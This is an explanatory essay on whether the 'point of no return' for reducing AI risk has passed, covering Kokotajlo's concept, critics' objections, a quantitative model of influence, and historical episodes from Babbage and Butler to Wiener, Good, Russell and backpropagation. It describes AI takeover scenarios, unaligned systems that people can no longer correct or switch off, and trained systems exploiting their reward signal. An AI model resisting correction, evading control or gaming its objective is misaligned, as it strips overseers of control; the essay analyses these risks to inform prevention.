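# Has the Point of No Return for Reducing AI Risk Already Passed, and Which Past Events Cost Us Influence?

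## What a point of no return is, and why its date is disputed

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The worry starts with the leading AI companies, which say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* describes AGI as AI capable of replacing humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A developer who builds superintelligence without having solved alignment may end up with a system that pursues something else and that people can no longer correct or switch off.

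The point of no return is the time after which a given group, with the actions open to it, can no longer significantly reduce AI risk. It would come before an AI catastrophe itself, possibly years before. Some writers put it a few years ahead, while others think it has mostly passed. Much of this disagreement is about the definition, so two people with identical beliefs about AI can give dates a decade apart.

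### Too late before any takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo set out the idea in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a short post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. Kokotajlo, later known for the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote the post on 21 October 2020 because he kept having to explain the same point in conversation.

In these conversations about careers, the reasoning was that someone who wants to help prevent an AI catastrophe, and who expects AI to take over in ten years, should not start a plan that needs twelve years to produce results. Kokotajlo accepted this reasoning but thought that people were using the wrong deadline. "AI takeover" suggests AI systems in firm political control of the world, giving humans orders and holding a monopoly on violence, which is too late a date to plan around. The date that matters for planning is "the day we AI risk reducers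 lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". This could come years before the milestones that forecasters like to track, such as the deployment of superhuman AGI or a doubling of the world's economic output within four years.

Kokotajlo gave three examples of how it could be too late while humans still ran everything. In the first, a developer has confined a superhuman, agentic AGI that nobody knows how to align. Other developers will soon have their own versions, and they will release them because there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. The only thing strong enough to oppose an unaligned AGI will be another unaligned AGI. The conquest might take years, but nobody can do anything to change the result.

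In the second example, weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy and begun to drive a slow takeoff, in which AI progress accelerates gradually. No system is superhuman, but capabilities improve much faster than alignment techniques. So much money is flowing that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow AI progress or keep AI out of positions of power. People later wish they had done more alignment research or built a political movement while the opposition was still weak.

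In the third, AI is good only at persuasion. Public debate has become so tribal that no AI project or government will take AI risk seriously, because factions with more money and data, and so better persuasion tools, have captured everyone's attention. Kokotajlo added a variant in which the community of people worried about AI risk breaks up, or gets worse at seeking the truth and finding good plans. Such a decline is usually harder for a group to notice than running out of time, because a group whose judgement has decayed may keep making plans as confidently as before.

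Kokotajlo credited a version of this idea to the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord was discussing existential risk in general, and his example was climate change, where the effects lag so far behind the causes that the world could pass the point of no return well before the worst harm arrives. He advised focusing on the time when someone can still act, and worrying less about when the event happens.

Kokotajlo conceded at the end of the post that influence over the future might drain away over several years rather than disappear in one day, and that the draining might have begun years ago and still be going on. Kokotajlo later edited the post to distinguish points of no return that AI brings about from those with other causes, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. Forecasts about AI concern only the first kind, but someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should consider both.

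In December 2020, Kokotajlo argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the point of no return could well arrive before world economic growth had visibly sped up, though he called the arguments inconclusive. It might come when an unaligned AI is deployed, when it finishes training, or years before either if less advanced systems had already made things go badly wrong. He repeated that it would probably be an extended period, but this time he also described it as the day on which the risk reducers lose *most* of their ability to reduce the risk. That differs from losing the ability to reduce it *significantly*. A person who could once have cut the risk by forty percentage points, and can now cut it by fifteen, has lost most of that ability but can still reduce the risk significantly. The choice between the two wordings can therefore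 move the date by many years.

### The falling ball

The most probing criticism came from a LessWrong commenter, in an exchange with Kokotajlo under his post *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. The exchange apparently took place during the site's retrospective review of posts from 2020, a vote whose results came out in February 2022. The commenter agreed that an outcome has to be prevented before it happens, but objected that Kokotajlo treated the point of no return as a feature of the world, like the date of an eclipse, when it is really a feature of somebody's plans. Some forum members call this the mind projection fallacy, which means mistaking a property of your own reasoning for a property of the thing you are reasoning about.

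The critic gave the example of a falling ball. Suppose someone drops a 1 kg ball and asks for the last moment at which anyone could stop it from hitting the ground. The answer depends on what is available to stop it. If the only tool is a net that holds below a certain momentum, the last moment is just before the ball reaches that momentum.

Gravity adds 9.8 metres per second to the ball's speed every second, so after *t* seconds a 1 kg ball has a momentum of 9.8 × *t* kg·m/s. A net that can stop a momentum of up to *X* can therefore catch the ball until *X*/9.8 seconds after the drop. (The original comment gives the net's limit in units of force, but this calculation requires momentum.) Without air resistance, a ball dropped from 100 m lands after about 4.5 seconds with a momentum of about 44 kg·m/s.

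| Strength of the net (kg·m/s) | Last moment at which it works | Height of the ball at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 1 second | 95 m |
| 19.6 | 2 seconds | 80 m |
| 39.2 | 4 seconds | 22 m |
| 50 | until impact | 0 m |

The ball, the height and the gravity are the same in every row. Somebody holding the second net has passed the point of no return while the ball is still 80 m up, but somebody holding the fourth passes it only by letting the ball land, if at all. A point of no return is therefore relative to a class of interventions, meaning the actions one assumes are available.

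This also means that nobody can use the date to choose the tools. The critic observed that it would be odd to use the last useful second to decide how strong a net to buy, since that second depends on the net's strength. Arguments about AI contain the same circularity. "It is too late for alignment research" and "it is too late for a treaty" are separate claims with separate dates, so "it is too late" is incomplete without saying what it is too late for.

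The example is closer to the career decisions Kokotajlo had in mind if the nets take time to unfold. If the 19.6 net needs a second and a half, the rescuer has to start within the first half second, well before the ball reaches its two-second mark. Similarly, a six-year doctorate has to begin at least six years before it is needed. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that detailed plans based on ready-to-use techniques look most valuable if AGI is close, whereas some of the work that pays off only if AGI is distant cannot be delayed without losing some of its value. Each plan thus has its own last starting date, and a group reaches its point of no return when that date has passed for every plan that would have made a real difference.

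The other extension is to let the rescuer improve the net while the ball is in the air. Alignment research partly does this. It may or may not stop a catastrophe by itself, but it expands what people can do later, and so can delay the point of no return.

When the point of no return falls depends heavily on which actions count as available. Another participant in the thread took the extreme case: if "could" covers anything physically possible, there is basically no point of no return, because somebody could always sit down at a computer and type in the source code of a friendly superintelligence. Nobody knows what to type, so a sensible class of interventions has to leave out actions that nobody has a way of finding. Reasonable people will differ on how much to leave out.

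Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with all of this and had never thought otherwise. The post spoke of a "we", a group or even a single person with some amount of influence that later events could shrink, so it had made the date relative from the start. The reply is fair but incomplete. Naming the group helps, since groups differ greatly in influence. An interview published by Rodriguez and Cox covers a decision that a US president might face in 2028 or 2029. One option is a deliberate deal with China to slow AI development, and Kokotajlo gives "buy time" as the first principle of such a policy. A president at that point would have a great deal of influence, while independent researchers might have almost none. But the actions must be named too, and the original post left them to the reader's imagination.

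### A loss without a date

The critic's deeper objection applies however carefully the group and its tools are specified. A falling ball is simple enough for one number to settle the matter, but the sources of influence over AI are so tangled that there is probably no identifiable moment at which it all went wrong. Finding such a moment would be a surprising empirical discovery that needed an explanation. A historian could record the time of an AI takeover because it is a physical event, whereas the "date" of a point of no return summarizes many judgements about what would have happened if people had acted otherwise. On this view, Kokotajlo had the emphasis backwards when he treated gradual loss as an afterthought to the single date. Influence is actually lost gradually, and the date is at best an approximation of that process.

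If that is right, the critic continued, then anyone pessimistic about alignment should think that most of the loss has already happened, especially if, like Kokotajlo, they expect AGI soon. The critic saw no simple answer to when it happened. In this account, some of the loss came when OpenAI launched, and some came in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment. Some came earlier, because Samuel Butler, a Victorian novelist who wrote about the evolution of machines, and Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer, were not the same person, and because the ancient Greeks did not discover natural selection.

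The list gets sillier as it goes back, presumably on purpose. It puts the founding of a company, by people who had a choice about it, on the same scale as something that did not happen in antiquity, and the idea of lost influence alone gives no way to decide where to stop. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post did name a year, 1837, and said that things might have gone differently if Babbage had kept his mouth shut, provided that AI is impossible to align, or at least much easier to build than to keep safe. The case for 1837 depends mostly on that condition. If nobody can ever make advanced AI safe, the only safeguard that works is never to start, and that safeguard fails early. If alignment is merely difficult, very little influence was lost in 1837, because later generations could still do the work.

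Kokotajlo responded to the objection that most of the loss lay in the past by saying that he had meant to define the term so that this would be false. He measures loss against the influence the group has *now*. Even if the risk reducers had far more influence five years ago, the point of no return is when most of the little that remains is gone. He admitted that the post had not made this clear.

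The rest of the exchange concerned the writing more than the idea. A third participant defended the single date as a toy model, useful for showing that feasible influence declines well before an AI kills anyone, just as the last chance to deflect an asteroid comes before it arrives. The critic answered that an author who offers a toy model should say so. Kokotajlo offered to add such a sentence if the post advanced in the review, but doubted that many readers had been misled. The critic had earlier spoken of a substantive difference in worldview, but by then no longer thought that anyone disagreed about anything of substance.

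That seems too conciliatory, because the two definitions answer different questions. Kokotajlo's definition suits someone choosing a career this year, who has to start from the influence that remains. It doesn't help someone who wants to know which past decisions did the damage, because under it the damage cannot already have happened. Kokotajlo did not regard the term as settled either, and on 2 September 2022 he posted *Replacement for PONR concept* (PONR is the usual abbreviation for "point of no return").

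### Influence as a quantity

One repair is to stop asking for the date and keep track of the quantity behind it. Fix a group and a class of interventions. Let R₀(t) be the baseline risk at time *t*, which is the probability of catastrophe if the group makes no special effort from then on. Let R∗(t) be the probability of catastrophe if, from *t* onwards, the group follows the best plan open to it. The group's influence is the difference:

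I(t) = R₀(t) − R∗(t)

Forethought works with much the same quantity when it assesses efforts to prevent an AI takeover, and takes their value to lie in the potential reduction in risk. (It treats this as one of two ways of affecting the long-term future, so influence in this sense does not cover everything that a person might do about AI.)

Influence cannot be negative, because making no special effort is always one of the available plans, and it cannot exceed the baseline risk. Anyone who puts AI risk at one in a thousand must therefore think that nobody has more than a tenth of a percentage point of influence to lose, and has little reason to search for a point of no return. The probabilities are also subjective estimates, so two observers who disagree about how hard alignment is will draw different curves for the same group. This is another form of the critic's complaint about maps and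 territories.

Suppose, using invented values, that people trying to reduce AI risk had 40 percentage points of influence in 2005, 25 in 2015 and 10 in 2026, and will have 1 in 2030, with influence declining linearly between each date and the next.

Someone who counts anything under 20 points as insignificant will find that influence crossed that line around the autumn of 2018, which puts the point of no return eight years in the past. Someone who follows Kokotajlo has to decide what "mostly dries up" means, and might settle on one fifth of today's 10 points. Influence falls to that level, 2 points, in the middle of 2029, which puts the point of no return three years in the future. These two people agree about every fact and every probability. They also agree that three quarters of the influence of 2005 has gone, so the critic's claim that most of the loss lies in the past is true, and so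 is Kokotajlo's claim that the date lies ahead.

The relative definition has a further peculiarity, which shows up when people in different years apply it to the same curve.

| Year of the judgement | Influence then (points) | One fifth of it | When influence falls that low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 40 | 8 | late 2026 |
| 2015 | 25 | 5 | early 2028 |
| 2026 | 10 | 2 | mid-2029 |

The date moves later each time the definition is updated, so someone who kept updating it would never find that the point had passed unless influence reached zero. In 2030, with one point of influence left, they would still be watching for the day it fell to a fifth of a point. That is tolerable in a planning tool, since it keeps attention on what anyone can still do. But it makes the definition useless for deciding whether it is already too late, because the answer is "no" regardless of the evidence.

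A fixed threshold gives a definite date, but the choice of threshold is arbitrary. On the same curve, a threshold of twenty points puts the date in 2018, while five points would put it in early 2028. Even with the twenty-point threshold, "too late" would be a strange description of 2026, when the best plan still removes a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Very few people in history have had an opportunity of that size. The claim that the point of no return has passed is therefore a weak reason to give up unless it comes with an estimate of how much influence is left.

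### More danger, same influence

The formula also separates an increase in risk from a loss of influence, which accounts of past mistakes tend to conflate. An event can make the world more dangerous without making anyone less able to help. Suppose that before an event the baseline risk is 20% and the best plan would reduce it to 5%. After the event, the baseline is 40% and the best plan would reduce it to 25%. The event has added 20 points of risk whichever course the group takes, but the group's influence is still 15 points.

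A critic could fairly object that the group has still lost half its power relative to the risk, because its best plan used to remove three quarters of the danger and now removes three eighths. The absolute reduction in risk is the right measure for deciding where effort does the most good, since cutting the risk from 40% to 39% is worth as much as cutting it from 20% to 19%. The proportional reduction is better for judging whether anyone is still in control of the situation.

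Influence also sometimes falls while the baseline risk stays the same. If the risk when the group does nothing stays at 40%, but the risk under its best plan rises from 10% to 35%, the group's influence falls from 30 points to 5. Kokotajlo's example of a community that falls apart, or becomes worse at finding good plans, is roughly this kind of case. A list of alarming events in AI would miss this loss of influence.

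Influence may also grow over time. One reader of Kokotajlo's post contrasted two pictures. In one, people can steer a little away from catastrophe today, less tomorrow, and after some decades only by a miracle. In the other, people today are trying to shape outcomes they cannot see, and tomorrow they will know more and be able to do more. Both can be true at once, because decisions become harder to reverse and competitors multiply while researchers learn what the problem is and governments start to pay attention. For example, nobody in 1960 could have tested an alignment technique on a modern AI system, however much time remained.

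If influence can recover, a point of no return has to be the time after which influence stays below the threshold for good, which is a stricter reading than people usually give the term. *AI Timelines and Points of No Return*, an essay that LessWrong readers were discussing in October 2025, defines a "soft" point of no return as the stage at which AI systems are so powerful that people could in theory turn them off, but no longer have the geopolitical will to do it. One reader objected that political will may be absent now, appear in a few years and then vanish again, so it is hard to see in what sense its absence is a point of no return. The same reader thought the framing useful as a first approximation.

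The objection is a good one, but it does not rule out every political example, because political will might return only after the systems have become impossible to switch off. It does show that "nobody will be able to act" does not follow from "nobody will act now", and many declarations that it is too late depend on that inference. The stricter reading also has a drawback, because nobody can be sure of having passed a point of no return without forecasting everything that might restore the lost influence.

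### Four questions for a past event

This shows what somebody has to establish before calling a past event a loss of influence, though it doesn't give the true date. Four questions are enough to separate the serious candidates from remote ones such as the Greeks.

1. **Who could have acted?** Influence belongs to a group, so a claim of loss has to name one. Nobody in classical Athens was trying to reduce AI risk, and a loss that falls on no one in particular is only a way of saying that history might have gone differently.

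2. **What could they have known?** An action that nobody had reason to consider was open to them only in the sense in which a friendly superintelligence is open to anyone with a keyboard. The test is the information that people had, or could have obtained with reasonable effort, at the time. What everyone learned afterwards does not count.

3. **What could they have done?** This fixes the class of interventions, and the answer has to be an action. No one could have arranged for Butler and Babbage to be the same man. Publishing a warning, refusing an investment, founding a different kind of organisation and passing a law are all things that people can do, and each has its own prospects and its own last useful date.

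4. **How much would the risk have changed?** The answer is a comparison with a counterfactual, that is, with what would have happened had the event not occurred or gone otherwise. If another company would have done the same thing six months later, the change may be close to nothing, however momentous the event looks. The comparison also needs both halves of the formula, the baseline risk and the risk under the best plan, because an event that raised them equally made the world more dangerous and left the group as much influence as it had before.

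## 1837 to 2000: early warnings and research choices

Before 2000, the events proposed as losses of influence are mostly warnings that nobody acted on and technical choices that researchers made for reasons unrelated to AI risk. The warnings are easier to present as missed chances because each has an identifiable author, date and audience. But several look weaker given what their author proposed, which in one case was to build the dangerous machine as soon as possible.

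### Babbage and Butler

One commenter proposed 1837 as the point of no return, on the condition that nobody can align AI. That year, Charles Babbage described his Analytical Engine in writing. The design had a "store" for numbers, a "mill" that did arithmetic on them, and punched cards that carried the instructions. An operator could make the machine do a different calculation by changing the cards, and the next step could depend on an earlier result. These are the essentials of a general-purpose computer. Babbage had built only small parts of the engine when he died in 1871.

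Nobody in 1837 had any influence over AI risk to lose. Ada Lovelace, who published the fullest contemporary account of Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843, wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If she saw no danger, others could hardly have been expected to. Even if Babbage had kept his design secret, this would probably have delayed computers very little, because later work didn't depend on it. Konrad Zuse began building program-controlled computers in Berlin in the 1930s without having heard of Babbage, and Alan Turing arrived at the idea of a universal computing machine in 1936 while working on a problem in mathematical logic.

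Samuel Butler (1863) gave an early warning in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He asked what sort of creature would succeed humans as masters of the earth, and answered that people were building their own successors. Butler had obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in the colony, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on mechanisation and evolution in the nineteenth century. He argued that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants, and that usefulness to humans did for machines what natural selection does for living things. People also kept giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he thought would one day serve the machines as intellect had served humans. The machines would then keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and would treat them quite kindly,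 because they would still need people to build and repair them.

Butler proposed destroying every machine at once, without exceptions, and argued that any objection that this was impossible only proved that "the mischief is already done". This may be the earliest claim that the point of no return has passed, but it is a poor argument, even setting aside his jokes. People in 1863 could have smashed their machines but were unwilling to. By Butler's own account, the machines could not reproduce without human help, so humans still had nearly all the control that mattered. He also considered only the most drastic intervention imaginable, and inferred that if it was impossible, nothing could be done.

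Butler worried about machines, but his examples were levers, watches and a steamship. Babbage designed a calculating machine but did not share the worry. The suggestion that some influence disappeared because they were not the same person presumably means that someone with both the worry and the design might have recognized calculating machines as the ones to fear, and might have begun asking how to control their purposes about eighty years before anyone built an electronic computer. Natural selection matters here because it shows how a process without foresight can produce minds with aims of their own.

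This is one of the few remote counterfactuals that have been partly tested, because people who shared Butler's worry eventually had working computers. Turing was the first. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave in Manchester in about 1951, he questioned the common view that nobody can make a machine think. He described a machine that would learn from experience under a human teacher, who would use two keys, representing pleasure and pain, to mark its behaviour as good or bad. He thought such machines would soon surpass humans, because they would not die and could improve one another's thinking. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

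Turing offered no plan to prevent this, and most of the talk is about how to build the machine. The text was published only after his death in 1954. Butler had given his warning ninety years earlier, in the 1860s, and developed it in *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have destroyed most of their machinery. A work of fiction was probably the most his warning could produce while there was nothing to experiment on.

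### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a *Science* article adapted from a December 1959 lecture, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can produce something people have not put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that rated possible moves by weighting factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces, and adjusted the weights by reviewing earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape" from their maker's completely effective control.

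Wiener worried that machines act faster than people can understand their actions, not that a checkers program would rebel. Someone may be able to switch a machine off but not find out in time that they should. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients have sound muscles but fall over because they cannot feel what position their muscles are in.

The other half of Wiener's argument was about machines that obey instructions literally, which is recognisably the alignment problem. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody would buy. A learning machine that controlled nuclear weapons would have to train on war games, because a real war would leave nobody to learn from it. If the scoring of the games differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. Wiener recalled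 W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. He concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's advice was less developed than his diagnosis. He wanted human understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance, which would have been a demanding rule if anyone had enforced it. He also asked scientists to imagine where new powers might lead, but he did not propose a research programme, an institution or a law.

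Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In passages collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. In his view, anyone who believed otherwise had to believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion too.

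Samuel was right about his own program, but his reply did not answer Wiener's main argument. The bottle factory could ruin its owner without a will of its own, just by carrying out its instruction, and Samuel himself insisted that machines do exactly that. The two men agreed more than either admitted, since both believed that the harm would come from people's instructions, but they differed over whether that was reassuring. Wiener had written in an earlier paper that machines threatened humanity only as an embodiment of human "stupidities and shortcomings". In his draft comments on that paper, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) quoted the remark and thought it still valid. He also called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and thought that events had shown them to be largely unjustified, which was a fair judgment of the first twenty years.

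The public could easily find this argument in the press, but it reached them as the latest version of an old story. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces newspaper coverage of both sides, including a report that IBM experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in *Fortune*, opened by placing the fear alongside Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice.

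### What Wiener could have done

One complaint is that some influence was lost in 1960, when Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment. This complaint is at least about a real person who had choices. He was 65, famous and willing to make trouble. In 1947 he had publicly refused to supply one of his papers for missile work, and in 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, to warn him about automatic factories. He had much less standing with the people starting AI research. John McCarthy, who coined the name "artificial intelligence", later said he chose it partly to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Those researchers and their funders could also have acted, and they had more say over what anyone built.

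Wiener knew enough in 1960 to state the problem, but he did not know when it would matter. Friends in the field told him that a program would play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, and he declined to make his own prediction. He also could not have known what a dangerous system would look like inside. He had a learning program with a few dozen adjustable weights, and very little that anyone discovered about controlling it would have applied to a modern system with many billions.

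Wiener could still have trained students to work on how a machine might infer what its user wants, which was close to his own mathematics. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman published a paper on a related problem, how to work backwards from a controller's behaviour to the goal for which that behaviour is best. Wiener could also have tried to make his rule about understanding and performance a professional norm. Halting the research was much less promising. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints a passage from Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948), in which he called the moral position of the science's founders uncomfortable. He went on to argue in the book that they could not even suppress it, because refusing would only leave the work to the most irresponsible engineers. AI developers now give much the same reason for continuing.

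A school of alignment research founded in 1960 would have had to survive a long period of looking pointless. Open Philanthropy's (2016) review of past AI forecasts found that after about 1973, few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. If, to use invented numbers, the school had a one-in-ten chance of lasting until there were systems worth studying, and its head start would then have cut AI risk by two percentage points, Wiener's decision made an expected difference of 0.2 percentage points. That is an enormous effect for one professor, but small compared with the tens of points that pessimists believe humanity has lost.

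Wiener had some influence and used part of it. The rest was modest, because others had to take up the work and had no reason to hurry, and it ended when he died in 1964.

### Good's advice was to build it

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, described how a machine could surpass human intelligence. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He wrote that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

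*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its usual form. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

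Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that this proviso gets less attention than it deserves. Good was relying on the machine to solve the control problem, which works only if the machine is already under enough control to be honest about it. Barrat also highlights the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good had seen computers help to win a war and hoped they might help with other dangers. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century.

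Good's paper is an odd example of an unheeded warning, because anyone who followed its advice in 1965 would have tried to speed AI up. Good later changed his mind. In biographical notes from 1998, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction" and thought that international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over. He wrote the notes at 82 for an award ceremony, where nobody read them out, and by then he had almost no influence over the outcome. He had been better placed to affect the research in 1960, when IBM asked him to evaluate an early neural network, but he wanted it to succeed.

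### A field with a fixed objective

In August 1955, McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon sent the Rockefeller Foundation the proposal that gave AI its name, asking it to pay for a summer study by ten people at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that researchers could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They defined the problem modestly, as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks notes that the proposal contains little else, with no account of what human intelligence is and no argument that machines can have it. It lists self-improvement among its topics but contains no suggestion that this might be dangerous.

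That aim leaves out whose purposes the intelligence would serve. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that this was where the field went wrong. In what he calls the standard model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and the designer supplies those objectives. If the designer leaves something out, a more capable machine produces a worse result.

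Russell would have the machine pursue the user's preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. The practical advantage shows up when somebody wants to switch the machine off. Take a system considering an action that has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 30% chance of costing the user 20:

- If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
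- If it asks first, and the user allows the good action and stops the bad one, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The system does better by leaving the user in charge. If its objective simply assigned the action a value of 10, the system would gain nothing by asking, and a user who reached for the switch would be an obstacle to getting that 10. The argument assumes that users know their own interests, and the benefit of leaving them in charge shrinks as the system becomes more certain or the user less reliable. Still, a willingness to be corrected can follow from the objective, without anyone adding it as a separate rule.

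Whether the field lost influence by choosing fixed objectives depends first on who chose them, and it is hard to find a point at which anyone did. Control engineers minimised a cost function, statisticians minimised a loss function and economists maximised utility, so AI researchers adopted an assumption that was already common in neighbouring fields. The founders of AI could have questioned it, and so could textbook writers, including Russell. From 1995 he and Peter Norvig taught the standard model in a book that more than a thousand universities came to use, so his criticism of that model is partly directed at himself.

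Researchers could have known about the objection, which Wiener set out in a leading journal in 1960. Good had written about giving machines the right aim the year before. The mathematics of uncertain goals was harder to find, but researchers had useful pieces of it by the 1970s. In 1998, Russell posed the problem of learning an agent's objective from its behaviour. Someone could have posed it fifteen or twenty years earlier, but nobody needed the answer. In checkers, for example, the objective is fixed, and a program that was uncertain whether its user wanted to win would have played worse.

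They could have funded and taught the alternative at little cost, so that by 2000 students would have learned it alongside the standard model. This is a more substantial candidate for a missed chance to reduce AI risk than anything Wiener could have done alone, because it would have changed the habits of a whole profession.

Its effect on AI risk is much less certain. Developers did start having systems learn objectives from people once the systems needed it. Paul Christiano and colleagues published an influential method in 2017, and since then developers have commonly asked people to compare a system's outputs, trained a second model to predict those judgements, and optimised the system for a high predicted score. The score comes from human behaviour, as Russell wanted, but during optimisation it is in effect a fixed objective again, and systems learn to exploit its mistakes. An earlier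 start might have produced a better method, but it would not have solved the further problem that a trained network may end up pursuing something other than the objective its developers used in training.

The choice was also still reversible in 2000, although the field had lost some decades of head start. No powerful system depended on the choice, and the people who could revise it were still working and mostly unaware of the argument.

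### From written rules to trained networks

For most of the twentieth century, AI researchers tried to write down what a machine should know. MYCIN, a program from Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics by applying several hundred rules, roughly of the form "if the organism has this shape and this stain, then it is probably of this type". A doctor who doubted the advice could ask which rules had led to it. If a rule was wrong, a programmer could find and rewrite it.

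A neural network contains no such list. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up its inputs, multiplied by numbers called weights, and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The designers can read every weight, but no single weight has a meaning on its own, and the information learned in training is spread over all of them. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) describes the technology as "more akin to something grown than something made". Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI company that builds such networks.

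The move to neural networks looks like a loss because developers could check alignment before deployment if they could read a system's goals as a doctor could read MYCIN's rules. Researchers knew early on that they had a choice. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described two fundamentally different approaches that researchers were investigating, only one of which aimed at a complete understanding of intellectual processes.

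The readable approach had ample opportunity to succeed. Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) analyzed what the simplest networks could not compute, and for well over a decade afterwards most American funding went to work with symbols and rules. That work succeeded in narrow fields. MYCIN's recommendations compared well with those of specialists in a blind evaluation, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using a method of judging positions that its designers had built largely by hand. Trained networks did not overtake chess programs of that kind until the late 2010s.

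Writing rules by hand failed wherever people could not say how they did something. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising a face or a spoken word, and decades of work on writing down common sense never produced a system that had any. A neural network won the main image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. The runner-up also relied on statistical learning, so by then hand-written rules were no longer competitive. With unlimited time, somebody might have built a readable system for one of these tasks, but a developer who insisted on one would have sold a worse product until it was finished.

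Rule-based systems also became harder to read as they grew. The largest commercial ones had thousands of rules, which interacted in ways no single engineer could follow. Wiener had made the general point in 1960 about a checkers program with a small set of weights, writing that automatic programming leaves the designer without an effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions. A transparent path to very capable AI may therefore never have existed, although a transparent path to moderately capable AI clearly did. A treaty or a law might have kept the world on that path, but no group in the 1980s wanted either.

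### How many people would have had to say no

One person might still have mattered if neural networks had depended on a single discovery. The obvious candidate is backpropagation, the standard method for training them. It calculates how much each weight contributed to a wrong answer, so that all the weights can be adjusted at once.

Take a network with two weights in a row, so that the output is y = w₂ × w₁ × x. Let x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, which gives 6, and suppose the right answer is 10. If the error is E = ½(y − 10)², it changes with the output at a rate of y − 10 = −4. The chain rule of calculus then carries this figure backwards through the network:

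- for w₂, the rate is −4 × w₁ × x = −8
- for w₁, the rate is −4 × w₂ × x = −12

Both rates are negative, so increasing either weight reduces the error. Moving each weight by a hundredth of its rate gives w₂ = 3.08 and w₁ = 2.12, and the output rises to about 6.53. Repeating the step brings the output to 10. The same backward pass works for a network of any size and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Nudging each weight separately to measure its effect would take a million runs for a million weights.

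Several people discovered backpropagation independently. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson worked out its essentials around 1960 for calculating flight paths. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, published the general version for computer programs in 1970 and did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos proposed it in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each described it in 1985, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the *Nature* paper that made it famous.

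Nobody could have kept backpropagation from others by refusing to publish it. If Hinton and both his co-authors had decided that the work was too dangerous, the method would already have been in print in more than one place. It would still have been in Linnainmaa's thesis even if everyone who discovered it in the 1980s had kept quiet. The method applies the chain rule, which is over three hundred years old, and anyone with a computer and a layered network has a reason to use it.

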